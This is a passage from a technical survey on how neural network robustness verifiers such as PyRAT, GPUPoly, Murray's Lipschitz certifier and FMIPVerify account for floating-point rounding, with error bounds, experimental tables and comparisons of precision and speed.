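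On Order3, for instance, the bound is about 1,000, roughly twice the difference of 512 between the two results. An analyzer that used this bound would have had to answer "unknown", which is the correct answer for this network.

### Order-independent rounding terms in an abstract domain

The earlier form of the result, in which the computed sum equals an exact sum of slightly altered terms, is more useful to an analyzer whose inputs range over a set, because an error bound for constants does not directly apply to such inputs. Jeannerod and Rump give this form for the inner product of two vectors of length n, where the products are rounded too. In any evaluation order, the computed result equals the exact inner product after each entry of one vector is changed by a relative amount of at most n·u, as long as no operation underflows or overflows.

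A neuron's weighted sum is such an inner product, plus a bias. Counting the bias as one more term, an analyzer can replace each weight w by the interval from w − (n + 1)u|w| to w + (n + 1)u|w|, and widen the bias in the same proportion. It must also add a small constant to cover underflow in the products. The result is an interval linear form over the real numbers, like those in Miné's method, but it encloses the neuron's output for every summation order. Backsubstitution may simplify it in the same way.

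Counting the bias as a term matters because software may add it at any point. Murray's 2026 robustness certifier, which addresses rounding in deployed networks, uses an error model in which the products can be summed in any order but the bias is added last. The model includes a factor that grows with the number of terms, and GPUPoly's rule has no such factor. Murray's computer-checked proof covers only sequential addition, so Murray relies on the textbook result for other orders.

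Allowing for every summation order need not make the bounds much wider. For the 784-input neuron discussed earlier, Miné's rules for a left-to-right sum widen the weights by about 395 × 2⁻²³ on average in single precision. The order-independent rule widens every weight by 785 × 2⁻²⁴. If the products are of similar size, the two totals are almost equal, because Miné's terms allow for all four rounding modes while the order-independent rule assumes rounding to nearest.

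If the rounding mode is also unknown, the analyzer has to use 2u instead of u. For example, adding nine tiny positive numbers to 2⁵³ one at a time under rounding toward +∞ raises the sum by 2 at each step. The total error is almost 18, while the bound for rounding to nearest is only about 9.

Knowing part of the order can make the bound much tighter. Lange and Rump show that hu can replace (n − 1)u if no term passes through more than h additions and h is below about 1/√u. For example, software that adds 1,024 terms in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, needs ten rounds, so the factor falls from 1,023u to 10u. This bound holds regardless of which terms the software pairs.

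### What the bound leaves out

The bound holds only if the network computes the sum by ordinary additions. Jeannerod and Rump point out that it covers software that splits a matrix product into blocks, but not faster methods such as Strassen's, which combine matrix entries before multiplying them. It also doesn't cover the Winograd convolutions that gave Jia and Rinard the most false guarantees. The bound still holds for a fused multiply-add, which rounds a product and a sum together, because this only removes a rounding.

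Overflow needs a separate check, because one summation order can overflow when another does not. In single precision, adding 3 × 10³⁸ twice and then subtracting it once produces infinity, while subtracting before the second addition gives 3 × 10³⁸. An analyzer can rule out overflow for all orders by checking that the sum of the magnitudes, increased by the error factor, is below the largest representable number.

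Some software also replaces numbers in the underflow range with zero, which requires a larger underflow constant. Murray's example is TensorFlow's single-precision code. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific code and reduced-precision accelerators to future work, and cites Szász and colleagues for the point that a mismatch between the actual and assumed arithmetic undermines any verifier.

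In low precision, the bound quickly becomes too loose to use as the number of terms grows. Half precision has u = 2⁻¹¹, so for a sum of 2,049 terms the allowed error is as large as the sum of all the magnitudes. Jeannerod and Rump acknowledge that the bound usually overestimates the error grossly. Still, large errors do occur in this format. For example, adding 4,096 ones in pairs returns 4,096, but adding them from left to right returns 2,048 because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048.

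The alternative to widening the bounds is to restrict the deployment. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment, and they point out that if it is deterministic, the analyzer can follow the actual summation order. *TAO* lists libraries that make operations reproducible and training systems that log rounding decisions for exact replay on other GPUs, but notes that both reduce performance and take engineering effort. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which all numbers have the same spacing. Adding such numbers is exact unless the sum overflows, so the order does not affect the result.

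## PyRAT and certifiers that bound rounding by other means

ERAN's analyzers add an allowance for rounding to the bounds they propagate through the network. Other tools subtract a single allowance at the end, encode rounding in the problem they give to a solver, or re-check finished results with directed rounding. PyRAT uses many of the same domains as ERAN but accounts only for rounding in its own computations.

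### PyRAT's domains and its rounding

CEA, the French research agency where Goubault and Putot worked on Fluctuat, has developed PyRAT since 2019. PyRAT came second in VNN-COMP 2024, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that the analyzer can run several domains side by side and intersect their results. It uses boxes by default, and users can add a reimplementation of DeepPoly, zonotopes with DeepZ's ReLU formula, and several extensions of zonotopes.

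A constrained zonotope extends a zonotope with linear inequalities on the noise symbols. For the ReLU example with input in [−1, 2], DeepZ's form is y = 2/3 + ε₁ + (1/3)ε₂, which has a lower bound of −2/3. PyRAT can add the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to recover the triangle relaxation, which a plain zonotope cannot express.

Finding the range of y then becomes a linear program, and Lemesle and colleagues avoid ordinary solvers because their answers are often unsound. They use the dual problem instead. Write the form as β + Σ αⱼεⱼ and each constraint k as bₖ + Σ Aₖⱼεⱼ ≥ 0. For any multipliers λₖ ≥ 0, the number

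β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|

is a valid lower bound. With only the constraint y ≥ 0, λ = 1 gives the exact bound, 0, while λ = 0.9 gives about −0.067, which is looser but still sound. PyRAT can therefore search for good multipliers with an approximate method such as gradient ascent. Only the final evaluation needs careful rounding. Chen and colleagues had to correct their solver's answer with a separate remainder term. Here the sum of absolute values already covers the remainder, because every noise symbol lies between −1 and 1.

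PyRAT rounds every operation outward. Lemesle and colleagues describe this as soundness with respect to real arithmetic and make no claim about the floating-point program that a user deploys.

A zonotope analyzer working in double precision also misses the ties in the single-precision network with scores x + 2⁻²⁵ and x, the example that exposed the gap in DeepPoly's printed formulas. For x in [1, 2], the analyzer finds a difference of exactly 2⁻²⁵, but the executed network returns equal scores.

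Users can switch sound rounding off to make the analysis faster. It is always off on a GPU, because PyRAT uses the PyTorch library there and cannot change the rounding mode. Lemesle and colleagues do not say how much time the sound mode takes.

In a small independent test, Tsao and Talbot ran PyRAT on nine problems with known answers, allowing five minutes for each and disabling its search for counterexamples by attack. With sound rounding on a CPU, PyRAT solved one problem. On a GPU it answered three, but in two of them it declared a property safe when a counterexample exists. They attribute the slow CPU runs to frequent switching of the processor's rounding mode. They did not run the CPU version with sound rounding off, so the test does not separate the slowdown due to mode switching from the effect of the different hardware.

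### Lipschitz bounds with an error term

A Lipschitz-based certifier bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, instead of propagating a set. Let m(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. If L is a Lipschitz constant for this margin, the margins at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. So if m(x) > Lε, the competitor cannot overtake the predicted class anywhere within distance ε of x. The certifier computes L once from the network's weights, and checking an image then takes little more computation than running the network on it. Distance here is Euclidean, whereas the experiments with DeepZ and DeepPoly limited the change in each pixel separately.

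The argument fails for the executed network, because rounding makes its outputs jump. In single precision, x + 2²⁴ returns 2²⁴ for x = 1 and 2²⁴ + 2 for the next larger x, which is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away. Over the reals, the same function has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Murray therefore applies the Lipschitz constant only to the real-valued network and bounds the distance between the two networks separately. Write m̂ for the margin that the executed network produces, and let x′ be any input within distance ε of x. The proof has three steps:

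1. At x′, the executed margin is at most E_ball below the real one.
2. Over the reals, the margin falls by at most Lε between x and x′.
3. At x, the real margin is at most E_ctr below the executed one.

Together they give

m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball.

The certifier accepts x if the right side is positive for every competing class. It must also rule out overflow in every layer, because the error model does not hold when overflow occurs.

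### How the error grows through the layers

Both error terms come from a bound Dₖ on how far the executed outputs of layer k can be from the real ones. Murray measures this distance for the whole layer at once, as the length of a vector. The input has no error, so D₀ = 0, and each layer gives

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

The factor αₖ limits how much the layer can enlarge an error it receives, and βₖ limits the new error it adds. Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, and let ‖|W|‖ be the same norm after removing the signs of the weights. For a ReLU layer with n inputs and bias b, and with r as an upper bound on the size of its input vector,

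- αₖ = ‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖;
- βₖ = κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖ + a tiny term for underflow.

Murray's definition of κ simplifies to (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which is about (n + 1)u when (n + 1)u is small. This has the same form as the order-independent error bound for sums. The second norm uses absolute values because rounding errors may not cancel even when the products do. The theory excludes sigmoid and tanh, which add their own rounding errors.

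Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The proof does not cover the certifier, which is a separate Python program. It computes with exact fractions except for the spectral norms, where it uses double precision and adds a bound on the rounding error. For the CIFAR10 network, this takes 19.5 seconds, while exact fractions would take tens of hours.

### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

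Lipschitz-based certifiers usually overestimate how sensitive a network is, so the overestimate might have been large enough to cover rounding errors. Murray tested this on an earlier certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), which computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of soundness over the reals.

The search starts from a test image and uses an attack to find a nearby point with a different label. It then narrows in on the boundary between the labels until it finds two points that the executed network classifies differently, even though the second lies within the radius the certifier guarantees for the first. Finally, it moves the first point outward to make the radius as large as possible. Murray found 30 such pairs for each of three image classifiers in half, single and double precision, and confirmed them all in exact arithmetic.

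In single precision, the radii were far too small to matter for image recognition. They grew as the precision fell, and some became large enough to matter.

Murray altered the networks to get false guarantees at an ordinary radius. He added a bias of at least a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a second bias that subtracts its effect from the output. The two biases cancel in real arithmetic. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so adding the first bias destroys much of the information in the neuron. The Lipschitz constants do not depend on biases, so the earlier certifier can still issue its guarantees. Murray found pairs of ordinary 8-bit images within the certified radius that these networks labelled differently.

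The new certifier rejected every counterexample that Murray tested for the unaltered networks. It certifies nothing on the altered networks, so its results there are sound but uninformative.

### The loss in certified robustness

The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust in single precision. The "worst case" column uses the error bounds as described. The "measured" column also uses the results of running the network on each image in double precision, which a developer can do before deployment.

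| Dataset | ε | Real arithmetic | Worst case | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

At the image itself, the certifier can replace the worst-case error with the measured distance between the single- and double-precision activations, plus a very small bound on the double-precision run's rounding error. The run also gives tighter limits on how large the activations can become near the image, and smaller activations cause smaller rounding errors.

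CIFAR10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, while the Lipschitz term grows only with ε. The input bound ‖x‖ + ε is 207 times ε for CIFAR10 but 35 times ε for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. On average, the error terms equal 109% of Lε for CIFAR10 and 8% for that EMNIST network.

Network width also affects the worst-case loss. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, Murray increased the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons. The share certified over the reals stayed near 82.5%, but the worst-case loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Using measurements reduced the loss to at most 1.4 points.

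Accounting for rounding changed no verdicts in double precision. In half precision, the certifier proved nothing on the standard test sets, even with measurements, because κ is too large. With u = 2⁻¹¹, κ is about 0.47 for a layer with 784 inputs and 3.5 for one with 3,072, so the bound on the new error in the first CIFAR10 layer exceeds the bound on that layer's output. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer fraction bits, κ is about 20 for 784 inputs.

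Accounting for rounding is therefore useless in the formats where counterexamples are easiest to find. Many accelerators multiply half-precision numbers but add the products in single precision, which would make the errors much smaller than in Murray's model.

### Encoding rounding for a solver

*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) accounts for rounding in a mixed-integer linear program. Its tool, FMIPVerify, first encloses the network's floating-point operations in intervals of real numbers. This produces a network over the reals that uses interval arithmetic, and the tool encodes that network exactly in the mixed-integer program. Liqian Chen, who led the work on floating-point polyhedra, is one of the developers.

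Intervals need not make such a program much more complicated. If y is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so multiplying it by an interval weight [w⁻, w⁺] can produce any t with

w⁻y ≤ t ≤ w⁺y.

These are two linear inequalities. Since a mixed-integer program represents ReLU exactly, the only loss of precision comes from the intervals that cover rounding.

The method has so far worked only on small networks. Murray reports that Yang and colleagues tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Murray's, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

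An exact encoding also depends on the solver's answer being correct. Tsao and Talbot tested Gurobi, which ERAN's refinement modes use, on a system of six trigonometric equations. They compared its solution with intervals that another solver guarantees contain a solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside their intervals, by about 10⁻¹⁴. An error that small rarely matters, and these equations are harder for Gurobi than the linear constraints of a ReLU network.

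Another approach is to translate the network into C code and give it to a general program verifier, which analyzes the floating-point operations directly. The code fixes the summation order and number format, so the verifier does not need to account for every possible order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. No configuration correctly proved more than 76 tasks safe. In its basic configuration, ESBMC answered 162 tasks correctly and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. In every configuration, PeSCo declared at least ten unsafe programs safe.

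### Re-checking selected certificates

Verifying a result can take less work than finding it, so an analyzer can search in ordinary arithmetic and use directed rounding only for the results its developers want to report. Xie and Alanwar (2026) do this in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. They study models such as Mamba, which read text one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size, and prove that a label stays the same however long the preceding text is.

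Part of the analysis is to find a box that the state can never leave. Suppose one number in the state follows the update h ← ah + u, with a in [0.8, 0.9] and u in [−0.1, 0.1]. Over the reals, [−1, 1] is such a box, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. In double precision with outward rounding, the same calculation gives slightly more than 1, so the check fails. The slightly larger box [−1.001, 1.001] passes, because the next value is at most about 1.0009. This check alone proves that the state stays inside, however the analyzer found the box. Miné enlarged unstable bounds for a similar reason.

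Xie and Alanwar compute in double precision, then re-check the reported certificates with outward rounding, apart from some exceptions that they list. For the re-check, they assume that the mathematical library evaluates functions such as the exponential accurately, and they support this assumption with measurements instead of a proof. Their guarantee covers the real-valued network with the double-precision constants in their code and the library's version of one activation function. They explicitly exclude a deployed single-precision network.

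Re-checking avoids the overhead of directed rounding during the search. The re-check will not recover a certificate that the first run missed because of rounding, but such misses only reduce the number of certificates found. Results without a re-check have no guarantee against the analyzer's own rounding errors.

### Error terms outside the abstract domain

PyRAT's guarantee could also be extended with a separate error term like Murray's. Suppose an analyzer proves that the real margin is at least M throughout a region, and the executed margin is never more than E below the real one there. If M > E, the property holds for the executed network. The analyzer needs no rounding terms for the network and may use any algebra valid over the reals. In the example with x + 2⁻²⁵, M is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and E, the standard error bound for the single addition, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the combined method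 would correctly leave the result uncertified.

Murray's error model covers any order of adding the products, so this combination would avoid the gap in GPUPoly's rule. It would also be easier to adapt to another number format, since only E has to change. The bound has to hold for the region that the analyzer examines, so for a box of pixel changes, Murray's formulas would have to be applied to a Euclidean ball that contains the box.

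Keeping rounding outside the domain can also preserve precision. Murray modified GPUPoly to compute in double precision while allowing for single-precision rounding in each product, though not in the additions. On CIFAR10, the share of images correctly classified and verified fell from 41.26% over the reals to 3.00% for the modified GPUPoly, and from 35.95% to 27.52% for Murray's certifier with measurements. GPUPoly had the easier task, because its box of allowed changes fits inside Murray's ball. According to Murray, GPUPoly lost more because its rounding allowances accumulate over all the products in backsubstitution, while the separate error term in Murray's certifier grows only once per layer.

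Using one number per layer loses information about individual neurons. Interval coefficients shrink when a neuron's weight in a later sum is small, and they disappear when ReLU sets the neuron to zero. Murray's recursion uses the full norm of every layer in both cases. The global Lipschitz constant is similarly coarse. On CIFAR10, Murray's attacks changed the label of 33.4% of the test images, and the certifier proved about 46% robust over the reals, including some that the network misclassifies. The remaining 20.5% were undecided before the certifier accounted for rounding.

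## What floating-point soundness costs in precision and speed

Sound rounding widens an analyzer's bounds and adds arithmetic, so it should reduce the number of properties the analyzer can prove and increase its running time. A clean measurement would run one analyzer twice on the same networks, images and hardware, changing only how it handles rounding. Murray came close to this for precision in 2026 with GPUPoly. No one appears to have published such a measurement for speed, although GPUPoly and PyRAT both have a switch that would make one possible.

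### Turning GPUPoly's allowance off

GPUPoly accounts for the network's rounding by moving every product outward to the next representable number. Murray changed the double-precision code to move each product p outward by u|p| + v instead, where u and v are adjustable. Setting both to zero removes this allowance, while setting u to 2⁻²⁴ and v to 2⁻¹⁴⁹ covers the rounding of products in a single-precision network. The linear bounds, test images and GPU stayed the same.

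The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and GPUPoly verifies. The last column gives results for GPUPoly's original single-precision code, which also computes its own coefficients in single precision.

| Dataset | Allowance off | Double-precision allowance | Single-precision allowance | Single-precision analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
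| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR10 | 41.26% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The double-precision allowance changed no verdicts. With the single-precision allowance, GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its verified images on MNIST but only 1.3% on the 47-class EMNIST network. With a half-precision allowance, it verified no images, and on three of the five networks it could not even confirm the label of an unchanged image.

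The single-precision column understates the loss because the modified code does not account for the rounding of additions or of the input. The analyzer's own outward rounding stays on throughout the experiment, so the results measure only the effect of allowing for the network's rounding. In double precision, the analyzer's rounding probably matters as little as the network's, since it widens each operation by a similar amount, but Murray did not test this. All five networks are fully connected and were trained for Lipschitz-based certification, so other networks may lose more or less.

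The loss also depends on how a tool accounts for rounding. Murray's own certifier, using measurements from a double-precision run, kept at least 98.3% of its verified images on four of these networks and 76.6% on CIFAR10. Across the five networks, using the measurements takes 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per image as using worst-case bounds alone; on CIFAR10, the time rises from 5.7 to 14.3 milliseconds.

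### The missing speed test

GPUPoly has a compile-time option, "strong floating-point soundness", that is on by default and adds the allowance for the network's rounding. Timing the analyzer with and without this option would show how much the allowance slows it down. Measuring the slowdown from outward rounding as well would require a third version that uses plain numbers instead of intervals.

Murray's published timings all include some form of the allowance. The version with the adjustable step, set for single precision, took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image, depending on the network. This is 12 to 13% less than the original double-precision code took. Computing the step with a few rounded operations may be faster than looking up the next representable number. However, the two versions verified different numbers of images, which could affect the time.

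The remaining evidence is the overhead that Müller and colleagues report. If running time depends on arithmetic alone, more than doubling the arithmetic should at least double the analyzer's running time. This estimate leaves out the effect of losing optimized matrix libraries.

Xie and Alanwar avoid most of this overhead by re-checking only selected certificates. They did not re-check their zonotope results or their comparison with auto_LiRPA, so some of the evidence for their method's precision comes only from ordinary double-precision runs.

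General program verifiers, which analyze the network's code directly, are at the other extreme. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the verifier CBMC gave the most correct answers. Its best configuration was correct on 375 of 912 tasks, but 299 of those answers were counterexamples. That configuration also reported counterexamples for 69 safe tasks.

### DeepZ against Fast-Lin

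In an older comparison, Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ, which accounts for rounding, and Fast-Lin, which does not, on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units. Each analyzer used one processor thread. DeepZ verified the same share of properties as Fast-Lin at all six perturbation sizes tested, between 0.005 and 0.03, and ran up to 2.5 times faster.

The equal shares are weak evidence that rounding reduces precision only slightly. Singh and colleagues say the two methods can be shown to be equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks, so a difference in the results could have been due to rounding. But DeepZ computes in double precision, where the rounding terms are tiny, and the test used at most 100 images per perturbation size. Such a test could miss an effect of rounding on a few verdicts per million.

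The running times of DeepZ and Fast-Lin don't isolate the effect of accounting for rounding, because the two analyzers use different techniques and separate code. Even two analyzers that both account for rounding can differ in speed by more than a factor of 2.5. DeepPoly and DeepZ share the ELINA library, yet DeepPoly was up to 7 times faster on a fully connected CIFAR10 network with 610 hidden units. On a convolutional CIFAR10 network with about 62,000 units, DeepPoly was 8 times slower, averaging 322 seconds against DeepZ's 39.

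The choice of linear bounds can also affect precision far more than double-precision rounding does. On an MNIST network with sigmoid activations and a perturbation of 0.03, DeepPoly verified 80% of the properties and DeepZ verified 23%. On a tanh network with a perturbation of 0.015, DeepPoly verified 94% and DeepZ verified 1%. Detecting the effect of rounding therefore requires keeping the bounds fixed.

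### GPUPoly against CROWN-IBP

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a GPU method that does not account for rounding. They report that CROWN-IBP was up to 45 times faster on networks trained to be provably robust and over 2,000 times faster on normally trained ones. The medians in their table give ratios of at most 48 and 890, and Müller and colleagues do not explain the figure of over 2,000. The table below shows some of the results, on 10,000 test images for the first four networks and 1,000 for the two residual networks.

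| Network | Training | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified by GPUPoly | CROWN-IBP, median | GPUPoly, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 500 | normal | 0 | 7,291 | 130 µs | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST ConvSuper | normal | 0 | 8,885 | 300 µs | 266 ms |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | CROWN-IBP | 4,071 | 7,122 | 190 µs | 9.04 ms |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 1,654 | 2,650 | 320 µs | 730 µs |
| CIFAR10 ResNet18 | PGD | 0 | 648 | 60 s | 397 s |
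| CIFAR10 ResNet34 | DiffAI | 126 | 229 | 59 s | 34.5 ms |

CROWN-IBP is fast mainly because it uses interval analysis for the hidden layers and runs backsubstitution only from the output. GPUPoly also runs backsubstitution from every hidden neuron whose sign is still undetermined, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds. The tighter bounds are why GPUPoly verified thousands of images on normally trained networks while CROWN-IBP verified none.

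The last row shows how much the implementation matters. GPUPoly was about 1,700 times faster than CROWN-IBP in that row, even though GPUPoly accounts for rounding. The available CROWN-IBP code did not support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own version, which lacked optimizations such as processing images in batches. GPUPoly also benefited from early termination on this network.

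CROWN-FULL would have been a better comparison, because it has the same precision as DeepPoly but does not account for rounding. Müller and colleagues left it out because its GPU implementation ran out of memory on most of their networks. That comparison would still have mixed the effect of rounding with the effects of GPUPoly's dependence sets and early termination.

### How large the rounding terms are in each format

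A calculation for a single neuron helps explain why the number format matters so much. Suppose the neuron has n inputs of magnitude at most 1, the absolute values of its weights sum to S, and the format has unit roundoff u. Ignoring the bias and underflow, rounding can change the weighted sum by at most about n·u·S, whatever the summation order. Changing each input by up to ε can change the exact sum by up to ε·S. Both expressions contain S, so one can compare n·u with ε directly.

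The table uses n = 1,000 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a perturbation size that Müller and colleagues used for several CIFAR10 networks.

| Network's format | Unit roundoff u | Rounding radius, nu | Ratio to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Single | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 |
| Half | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 | 16 |

In double precision, the rounding radius is negligible next to the perturbation whose effect the analyzer bounds. In single precision it is still small for one neuron, but in half precision it is many times larger than the perturbation.

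Nu is larger relative to ε when ε is small and the layer is wide. For GPUPoly, Murray used a perturbation of 0.00254 on a CIFAR10 network with 3,072 inputs. In single precision, nu is then 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 7% of ε. For the MNIST network, with 784 inputs and a perturbation of 0.0107, nu is 0.4% of ε.

The half-precision figure applies when the hardware rounds every partial sum to half precision. If the hardware adds in single precision instead, the product of two half-precision numbers is exact, so rounding errors come only from the additions and the final conversion back to half precision. With rounding to nearest, the additions contribute at most about 6 × 10⁻⁵S and the conversion at most about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴S. Together these bounds are about 2% of the perturbation's effect, rather than 16 times it.

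### How the error grows over layers

Consider an analyzer that uses plain intervals, and suppose that every neuron has n inputs and that its absolute weights sum to A. After k layers, values can reach Aᵏ, and the perturbation can change them by up to εAᵏ. Each layer multiplies the rounding error it receives by up to A and adds a new error of up to nuAᵏ. Ignoring biases and terms in u², the error bound is

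Eₖ = A·Eₖ₋₁ + nuAᵏ = k·nuAᵏ.

The ratio of rounding to perturbation is therefore k·nu/ε, which grows only linearly with depth. For ten layers with 1,000 inputs per neuron and ε = 8/255, the ratio is about 2% in single precision.

The ratio of rounding allowance to coefficient size can grow much faster in backsubstitution, which is more precise because coefficients with opposite signs cancel. Rounding allowances are never negative, so they only add up. Suppose backsubstitution through each layer combines 64 terms of equal size with random signs and equal allowances. Their sum is typically about √64 = 8 times as large as one term, while its allowance is 64 times as large as one term's. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of about 8 per layer.

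In single precision, the relative uncertainty starts near 2⁻²⁴. After eight layers it has grown by a factor of 8⁸ = 2²⁴, so the uncertainty is about as large as the coefficient. In double precision, the relative uncertainty after eight layers is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Trained weights are not random, so this is only a rough model. It does fit the results for GPUPoly, which lost no proofs in double precision but lost most of them on three of the five networks in single precision. At least four of the five networks have eight or more hidden layers. Murray's separate error term grows more slowly because it multiplies an existing error mainly by the norm of the signed weight matrix, which accounts for cancellation.

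### Small margins

As before, let M be the margin that the analysis proves over the reals, and E the most that rounding can reduce it. If M is positive but no greater than E, the analyzer has to answer "unknown". The loss of precision is the share of images for which this happens.

In the interval example with A = 2, the rounding error in one score after ten layers is at most 0.61 in single precision and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ in double precision. Two scores can err in opposite directions, so E is twice this bound, or about 1.2 in single precision. A proof with M = 0.5 would still hold in double precision but not in single precision, while a proof with M = 5 would hold in both.

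These are worst-case bounds, and actual rounding errors are usually much smaller. Murray found counterexamples for three unaltered image classifiers. An attack on every certified test image for these classifiers, at the usual perturbation sizes, found no 8-bit image within the certified radius that the single-precision network labelled differently. The known counterexamples for these networks are on specially constructed inputs, at the following distances.

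| Format in which the network runs | Distance between the two inputs |
|---|---|
| Double | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

Many of the proofs lost in single precision may therefore be for images on which the executed network is robust. An analyzer still can't assume that rounding errors are small, because they depend on the weights. The same attack refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for the MNIST network with large cancelling biases, which has nearly the same accuracy as the original, and 370 (7.9%) of those for the corresponding CIFAR10 network.

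### Worst-case bounds in very deep models

*TAO*, which covers much larger models, describes propagating worst-case rounding bounds as impractical for deep models. It instead bounds the rounding error of one operation at a time, such as a matrix multiplication, and takes that operation's inputs as given. The models are the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion parameters), and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, all running in single precision.

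One of the paper's experiments shows why propagating the bounds would be difficult, though the paper does not report an attempt to do so. In the experiment, an attacker tries to change the model's prediction by altering the output of every operation by any amount within its worst-case rounding bound. When the target was one of the classes closest to the predicted one, the attack succeeded on BERT-large for 58.6% of 500 inputs. It succeeded for 12.6% on Qwen3-8B and never on ResNet-152.

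An analysis that allowed each operation any error within these bounds could not confirm the prediction on any input where the attack succeeded, even if the input were fixed. A robustness verifier also has to cover a range of inputs. The zero for ResNet-152 does not show that an analysis would succeed there, because the attack may have missed errors that would change a prediction.

For the transformer models, *TAO* found differences between GPUs that were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152, the differences did not grow systematically with depth. The results suggest that worst-case bounds are too loose for models of this size, but they do not suggest that rounding usually changes the models' predictions.

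A probabilistic bound can be much tighter. For a sum of n terms, *TAO* replaces the factor (n − 1)u with about 4u√(n − 1), which holds with at least 99.93% probability if rounding errors behave randomly. For 1,000 terms, this reduces the factor from 999u to about 126u. With these bounds, the attack succeeded on at most 2.4% of inputs for Qwen3-8B and never for the other two models.

However, a verifier that used this probabilistic bound could no longer guarantee its result for every input, because rounding errors can all have the same sign. For example, if a program adds a hundred ones to 2⁵³ one at a time in double precision, the result is too small by 100, but the bound allows an error of only about 40.
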